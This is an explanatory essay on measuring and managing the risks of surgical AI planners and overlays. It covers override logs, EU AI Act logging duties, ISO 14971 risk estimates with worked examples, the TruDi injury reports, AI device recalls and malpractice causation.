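A change in a hospital's override rate can be as hard to interpret as the rate itself. Suppose the rate at Hospital A falls from 8% to 4.6% in the year after a software update. The update may have halved the planner's errors, from 100 to 50 per 1,000 recommendations. If surgeons still reject 70% of wrong recommendations and about 1% of right ones, they will override 46 per 1,000 and miss 15 errors. Or the planner may be no better, and the surgeons may have stopped looking closely. If they reject 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 6 of the right ones, they will also override 46 but miss 60 errors.

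The hospital could distinguish these explanations by running the old and new versions on the same past scans and having an expert compare the plans, but only if the log includes the version number. In Lu's study the software stayed at version 1.0 throughout, which makes the results easier to interpret, but commercial products rarely go five years without an update.

A change in the mix of patients can have the same effect. Suppose surgeons override 2% of plans for routine knees and 20% for badly deformed ones. If badly deformed knees rise from 10% to 40% of the hospital's cases, the override rate rises from 3.8% to 9.2%, although neither the surgeons nor the software have changed. Reporting the two kinds of knee separately solves this problem if someone recorded the deformity before the operation.

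Override logs are also harder to interpret when the software learns from them. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that future models could keep learning as a surgeon plans more cases, so that the plans follow changes in her technique. She would then tend to make fewer corrections as the model imitated her better. But if she began to approve plans without checking them, the model would learn from its own proposals as if they were her preferences, and the drop in corrections would still look like improvement.

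It is hard to judge an override by the patient's outcome, because a log can contain only the outcome of the course the surgeon took. When Lu's surgeon implanted a different cup from the one in the plan, nobody could learn how the planned cup would have done. No patient in the study needed another operation within 24 months, but that can't show whether the surgeon's changes were necessary. Two patients had lasting nerve injuries, and the results don't link these to either accepting or departing from the plan.

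Sometimes the surgeon's choice also determines whether anyone learns the diagnosis. Suppose a tool recommends removing 120 thyroid nodules, and surgeons remove 100 and monitor the other 20. Pathologists examine the 100, so the log shows how many contained cancer. For the 20 overrides, it shows nothing unless a nodule grows or someone takes a biopsy. If neither happens for two years, the overrides may look wise even if several of the nodules were malignant. Li and Wang discuss this problem, called partial verification, as a source of bias in thyroid AI. They add that some thyroid cancers would never have caused harm, so finding cancer in a removed nodule doesn't prove that the operation helped.

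An expert panel that judges plans from the information available at the time avoids some of these problems. It can assess a plan that nobody carried out, and it isn't misled by good or bad luck. The panel must not know the outcome, because a plan looks much worse to someone who knows the patient was injured.

### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the manufacturer after sale and by the hospital during use. Articles 19 and 26 require manufacturers and hospitals to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise.

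AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. The Act's duties for high-risk AI don't yet apply to such devices. The National Law Review reports that amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date, a year after the original deadline, is for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices.

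The Act lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no comparable list for surgical planners, and it doesn't mention the surgeon's earlier plan or her reasons. A manufacturer could plausibly comply with a log showing that version 3.2 produced a plan at 14:05 and that someone approved it at 14:06.

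Hospitals that want to learn from overrides will therefore have to ask for the missing fields when they buy the software. They will also need to keep the records much longer than six months, since Lu and colleagues measured their main outcome two years after surgery.

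## How do these measurements enter a risk assessment?

A manufacturer has to estimate how often an anatomical overlay will lead to an injury, and how bad the injuries will be, before selling it. The usual method is ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its safety rules. An overlay can harm a patient only through what the surgeon does with it, so the estimate requires data on surgeons' behaviour, which has to come from counterfactual tests, planted errors and override logs.

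### From a wrong patch of colour to an injury

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. *Risk control* means the decisions and measures that reduce a risk or keep it within set limits. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after risk control.

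These terms suit physical devices. A hot surface is a hazard, a hand resting on it is a hazardous situation, and a burn is the harm. Software is more awkward, because, as the Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out, wrong information can't injure anyone directly and is only a link in a chain of causes. For the gallbladder overlay, the chain might run as follows:

1. The overlay leaves part of the main bile duct outside its green alert zone.
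2. The surgeon accepts the boundary and moves her instrument towards the duct.
3. The duct is now within reach of a cutting instrument. The instrument is the hazard, and its position is the hazardous situation.
4. She cuts the duct, which is the harm.

van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains that a manufacturer can split the probability of harm into two parts, P = P1 × P2. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. In the chain above, the surgeon's acceptance of the wrong boundary belongs in P1. A manufacturer could instead treat the wrong overlay itself as the hazardous situation, which would move her acceptance into P2. The product is the same either way, provided the manufacturer counts her review only once. If it assumes in P1 that she will reject most wrong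 overlays and in P2 that she will notice the duct before cutting, it needs evidence that these are two separate checks.

One hazardous situation can also lead to several harms, such as a few minutes' delay, bleeding, a divided bile duct or death. The manufacturer has to assess all of them, because a frequent mild harm can pose a larger risk than a very rare severe one.

The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria, taking account of regulations and the state of the art. The standard also doesn't cover the decision to use a device in a particular procedure, so a hospital can't settle that question by citing the manufacturer's file.

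### Where each measurement goes

| What the estimate needs | Where it can come from |
|---|---|
| How severe the harm could be | The tool's classification, as a first guide |
| How often the tool is wrong | Validation studies and silent mode |
| How often it changes plans, for better and for worse | Counterfactual tests |
| How often its errors get past the surgeon | Planted-error tests, and expert review of the accepted outputs in a log |
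| How often an accepted error injures the patient | Follow-up of patients |

Classification schemes such as the IMDRF's help assessors estimate the severity of harm because they rank a tool partly by how serious the patient's condition is. But each tool gets only one category and can cause several harms, so assessors still need to list those harms.

Risk also depends on whether the surgeon can undo the mistake. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft manuscript by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, argues that surgical AI carries distinct risks because it guides irreversible actions in real time, when nobody can cross-check it. It proposes three tiers of risk, with AI-guided navigation around critical anatomy in the highest and basic planning software without real-time guidance in the lowest. Placing navigation in the highest tier makes sense, but placing planning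 software in the lowest is doubtful for knee replacement, where a surgeon who accepts a plan unchanged has settled every cut before the operation starts.

A risk assessment uses counterfactual tests to estimate how much a tool changes treatment plans. If a risk calculator never changes a plan, its errors can't harm patients through the choice of treatment, but it can't improve that choice either. A tool that changes many plans can do a lot of harm or good.

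### A worked example with 10,000 operations

The inputs here are illustrative. Surgeons use an overlay in 10,000 gallbladder removals, and it is wrong in 5% of them, or 500. In all 500, the surgeon would have chosen a safe line without it. Surgeons accept 60.6% of the wrong overlays, the rate from the experiment with still frames, and 10% of the accepted errors cause harm. The overlay also prevents 200 mistakes, each of which would have had the same 10% chance of causing harm. The last column changes only the acceptance rate.

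| | 60.6% of errors accepted | 30% of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overlays | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong overlays that surgeons accept | 303 | 150 |
| Harms that the overlay causes | 30 | 15 |
| Surgeons' mistakes that it corrects | 200 | 200 |
| Harms that it prevents | 20 | 20 |
| Net result | 10 more harms | 5 fewer harms |

In the notation of ISO 14971, P1 is about 3% in the first column, P2 is 10%, and the probability of harm is 0.3% per operation. The overlay breaks even when surgeons accept 40% of its errors. With acceptance still at 60.6%, the developer could also reach break-even by improving the software so that it is wrong in about 3.3% of operations instead of 5%.

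The overlay changes 503 plans in the first column (303 for the worse and 200 for the better) and 350 in the second. The plan-change rate is 5.0% when the overlay does net harm and 3.5% when it does net good. By this measure, the tool that assists less is better for patients in this example.

All of the inputs are uncertain. The 60.6% rate comes from 71 wrong overlays, so the true rate under those conditions could be from about 49% to 71%, which gives 24 to 36 harms. If surgeons would have made the same mistake without the overlay in 100 of the 500 cases, the overlay would cause 24 harms rather than 30.

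The 10% figure may be too high for the worst injuries. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 15 to 36 of every 10,000 gallbladder removals, so 30 extra injuries would about double the usual rate. The figure is more believable if most of the harms are minor, such as small bleeds, but then the net result is misleading because it counts all harms equally. For example, an overlay that caused 30 small bleeds and prevented 20 bile duct injuries would be well worth using.

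Keeping the number of accepted corrections fixed at 200 is probably the most optimistic assumption in the last column, because surgeons who become more suspicious of the overlay will also reject some of its good advice. If they accepted only 100 of its corrections, it would prevent 10 harms and cause 15, so it would again do more harm than good. For the overlay to prevent more harm than it causes, surgeons have to get better at telling right overlays from wrong ones, and just accepting fewer of them may not help.

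### Why surgeon review needs a measured catch rate

If a manufacturer lowers the probability of harm in its risk file because "the surgeon reviews every output", it is guessing how many errors surgeons catch. That guess alone can change whether the overlay appears to help or harm patients overall. If surgeons catch 90% of wrong overlays, 50 errors get through and cause 5 harms, and the overlay appears to spare 15 patients per 10,000. With the 39% catch rate from the still-frame experiment, the same overlay harms 10 more patients per 10,000 than it spares.

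ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to verify that each risk control is in place and, separately, that it works, as van Vroonhoven explains. If the risk control is surgeon review, a button that hides the overlay and a paragraph in the manual would satisfy the first requirement. Satisfying the second requires giving surgeons wrong outputs and counting how many they catch.

The standard also ranks controls. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, followed by a protective measure, such as a barrier or an alarm, and then by information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training. An overlay that switches itself off when it detects severe inflammation comes close to the first, if it detects inflammation reliably. A prompt before the surgeon divides the duct resembles the second. An instruction to "verify all outputs" belongs to the third, and we can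 assume little about its effect, since the physicians who had 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong diagnostic advice.

A manufacturer probably could not argue that a surgeon who follows a wrong overlay has misused the product. The related standard on usability counts *use errors* as part of normal use, and defines them as actions, or failures to act, that lead to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider any misuse that could result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and so many experiments have found automation bias that it would be hard to call it unpredictable. Trusting a plausible overlay also falls outside *abnormal use*, a separate category that covers reckless use and deliberate disregard of safety information.

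A useful risk file would give the probability of harm both with no review by the surgeon and with her measured catch rate, so that a hospital can see how much of the claimed safety depends on its own surgeons. Van Vroonhoven recommends estimating the risk only with a control in place when that control is always part of the device's design, since the device never exists without it. This is sensible for the insulation on a cable, but it is easy to misapply to a surgeon's review, because she isn't part of the design and her catch rate will vary with her experience, her workload and the hospital.

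The manufacturer must also check that a control doesn't create new risks. Surgeons in the still-frame experiment rejected 23% of correct overlays, and any delays or worse cuts that result from such rejections belong in the file.

If the residual risk is still too high and further control isn't practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the benefits, including the 200 corrected mistakes. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding badly inflamed gallbladders) or abandon it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer has to collect information actively rather than wait for complaints. Override logs would work well for this if they let someone review accepted outputs.

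In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The final draft, which ISO put to a vote in February, called human oversight "critical" for devices that act with little or no direct user action. It recommended that the risk team include people who understand how explanations can bias a user's reading of the output. The draft added no new requirements, and the guidance doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. It therefore doesn't cover fluent wrong answers from a tumour-board chatbot, which are arguably the hardest kind for a surgeon to catch.

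### System, user and institution

Surgeons have their own framework, which covers more than the manufacturer's share of these risks. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) trace risk to three sources in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES).

The system can be wrong because its training data underrepresented some patients or contained labelling errors, or because its developers optimised the wrong measure. In one of the white paper's examples, a program identifies surgical events with 98% accuracy but misses bleeding behind surgical smoke. A generative model can also falsely report a heart condition in a healthy patient.

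Automation bias can lead users to accept wrong output. Confirmation bias can lead them to reject correct output, as when a surgeon who is sure of her first reading of the anatomy dismisses a correct warning and cuts the bile duct. Users can also apply a tool to the wrong patients, for instance by using a risk score designed for planned hernia repair on an emergency trauma case.

The institution can buy tools department by department, so that nobody sees the whole risk. It can also fail to audit them, and a tool may then slowly get worse until a patient is injured.

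The framework has no numbers, but it corresponds closely to the worked example. Faults in the system determine how many of the 10,000 overlays are wrong. Automation bias increases the number of accepted errors (303 in the example), and confirmation bias reduces the number of corrected mistakes (200). The institution decides whether to measure these quantities and influences all of them through training, auditing and its choice of patients.

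Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the combination with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. The model can make several weak safeguards look safer than they are, because people tend to multiply their failure rates as if the failures were independent. In surgery they often aren't independent. For example, severe inflammation makes the anatomy harder for both the software and the surgeon to recognise.

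Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 gallbladders are badly inflamed, and that the overlay is wrong on 230 of these and on 270 of the other 9,000. If surgeons accept 80% of the errors in inflamed cases and 40% in the rest, they accept 292 errors, which cause 29 harms. A hospital that ran a planted-error test using only ordinary gallbladders would measure an acceptance rate of 40% and predict 20 harms, the same number the overlay prevents. It would conclude that the overlay causes no net harm, when the overlay actually causes nine more harms than it prevents.

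The white paper recommends a governance committee in each hospital, regular performance audits, and certification for surgeons who use specific tools. Certification makes most sense if it includes a planted-error test, because a certificate for attending a course would show only that a surgeon had been taught about automation bias.

### The TruDi reports

The numbers used in the worked example are rarely available for real injuries. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, after the device had been on the market for about three years, its seller Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and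 calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon specifies.

Before the change, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

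Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon had operated on them, in June 2022 and May 2023, using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. One patient alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, and her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. The other patient alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market with a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters couldn't verify the allegations.

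Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that "no credible evidence" connects the system or its AI to any alleged injury. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it. The suits were still in progress when Reuters published its report.

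Integra is right that the jump from eight reports to at least 100 doesn't establish a cause. The most important missing number is how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi before and after the change. Eight reports from 10,000 operations and 100 from 125,000 would be the same rate. The second period was also somewhat longer, at about four years, and people who hear about a problem are more likely to report one. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that the reports alone aren't enough to assign blame.

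Even a real rise in the injury rate might have a cause other than the AI. The update may have changed other parts of the system, or surgeons may have started to use it on more difficult patients. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries and can injure either even when they use no software. Most of the alleged errors concerned instrument position, whereas the AI features, as Acclarent described them, label anatomy and plan a path. The fault could therefore lie in the tracking, which a navigation system needs with or without AI.

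None of this shows that the device is safe, because injuries can also go unreported. A twelvefold rise is a good reason to look for the missing numbers. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer must review such reports even without proof of causation, and check whether its earlier estimate of the risk still holds.

To help settle the question, investigators would need counts of operations for each software version, so that they could turn the reports into rates. The injury rate for similar navigation systems without AI over the same years would show how much of any rise was common to all of them. For each injured patient, investigators would need the fields in a good override log, especially the software version, what the screen showed, and the path the surgeon intended to take before he saw it. They would also need to compare the instrument's displayed position with its true position, which a later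 scan of the injury might reveal. If the display was accurate, the system probably didn't mislead the surgeon about the instrument's position. If it was wrong, investigators would still need to ask whether he relied on it and whether he would have gone somewhere else without it.

The surgeon's recollection is a poor substitute for these records, partly because he received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Some of the relevant material is in the court files, but a protective order keeps it from the public.

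The FDA's wider data have the same limits. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the others may also involve AI, because a surgeon misled by a display may report only that the patient bled.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are somewhat better evidence than injury reports, because a recall means someone has identified a fault to correct. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them (6%) accounted for 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Reuters reports that this is about twice the rate for all devices authorised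 under similar rules. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost function. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found a similar association among 903 AI devices. Those with missing information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Neither finding shows that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls, since companies that test on patients may also be more careful in other ways. Still, it would be surprising if testing made no difference. Most AI devices reach the US market without a required test on patients, because their makers can cite an earlier product, which may not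 have used AI.

The early recalls suggest that a risk assessment should place little confidence in a manufacturer's first estimate of its software's error rate until the product has been in use for about a year. Recalls are much less informative about whether surgeons catch the errors. If a planner produces a bad plan in one case in 50, as its maker said it would, and surgeons approve nearly all of the bad plans, there may be no product fault to prompt a recall. Ren and Caiani did find that devices with use-related problems had an estimated 3.33 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which is compatible with no increase or a very large one.

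A device without a clinical study probably has no measured catch rate. The manufacturer may have tested the algorithm on stored images and still not know how often surgeons would overrule it.

### The counterfactual in court

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonably competent surgeon would have given in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. This requires comparing what the surgeon did with what a competent colleague would have done, and comparing the patient's injury with what would have happened after a different decision.

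Suppose a surgeon follows a wrong overlay and divides the bile duct. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a court can find her negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the error. Judges have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software. Planted-error tests could complicate such cases. If three in five surgeons accept the same wrong overlay in a test, her lawyer can argue that a competent surgeon might well have done the same. The patient's lawyer can answer that being common does not excuse the mistake, and that the hospital should never have relied on her to catch the overlay's error.

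The patient might also sue the developer for a defective design, inadequate testing or failing to warn about known limits, or the hospital for poor vetting or monitoring. The developer's best defence may be that the surgeon would have cut in the same place without the overlay. This defence is strong if she marked the same fatal line on the screen before switching the overlay on, and very weak if she marked a safe one. Without such a record, both sides have to rely on averages.

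Average injury rates from a trial can support an injured patient's legal claim if the tool raises the rate enough. Suppose a trial finds 20 injuries per 10,000 operations without an overlay and 40 with it. At least 20 of the 40 injured patients would have escaped injury without the overlay, so the probability of necessity for a typical one is at least 50%, right at the "more likely than not" threshold that US civil courts commonly use. If the overlay reduces injuries overall, the trial gives a minimum probability of zero, even though the overlay may still have caused some patients' injuries. In the worked example with 30% acceptance, the overlay prevents 20 injuries and causes 15. A risk assessment can count that as a net benefit of five, but a court hearing a claim from one of the 15 injured patients can't offset that patient's injury against the ones prevented.

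When a surgeon rejects correct advice, the assessment compares what happened with what would have happened if she had followed the tool, rather than with what she would have done without it. Suppose the overlay correctly marks the duct, and she overrides it and cuts there. Assessors can read the tool's exact advice in the log, so it is easier to establish what following the tool would have involved than what she would have done without it. The outcome of following the advice can still be uncertain. A surgeon who had kept clear of the duct would presumably not have divided it, but nobody can know how a patient would have walked if the surgeon had accepted advice to use an implant one size larger.

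Rejecting the software isn't a safe legal choice either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged cases where an AI recommended departing from standard care. After a bad outcome, respondents blamed clinicians who rejected the recommendation at least as much as those who accepted it. Courts may see it differently, and formal precedent is scarce. If courts agree with the public, a surgeon who doubts the software has a strong reason to record her reasoning before operating, whether or not she follows the recommendation.
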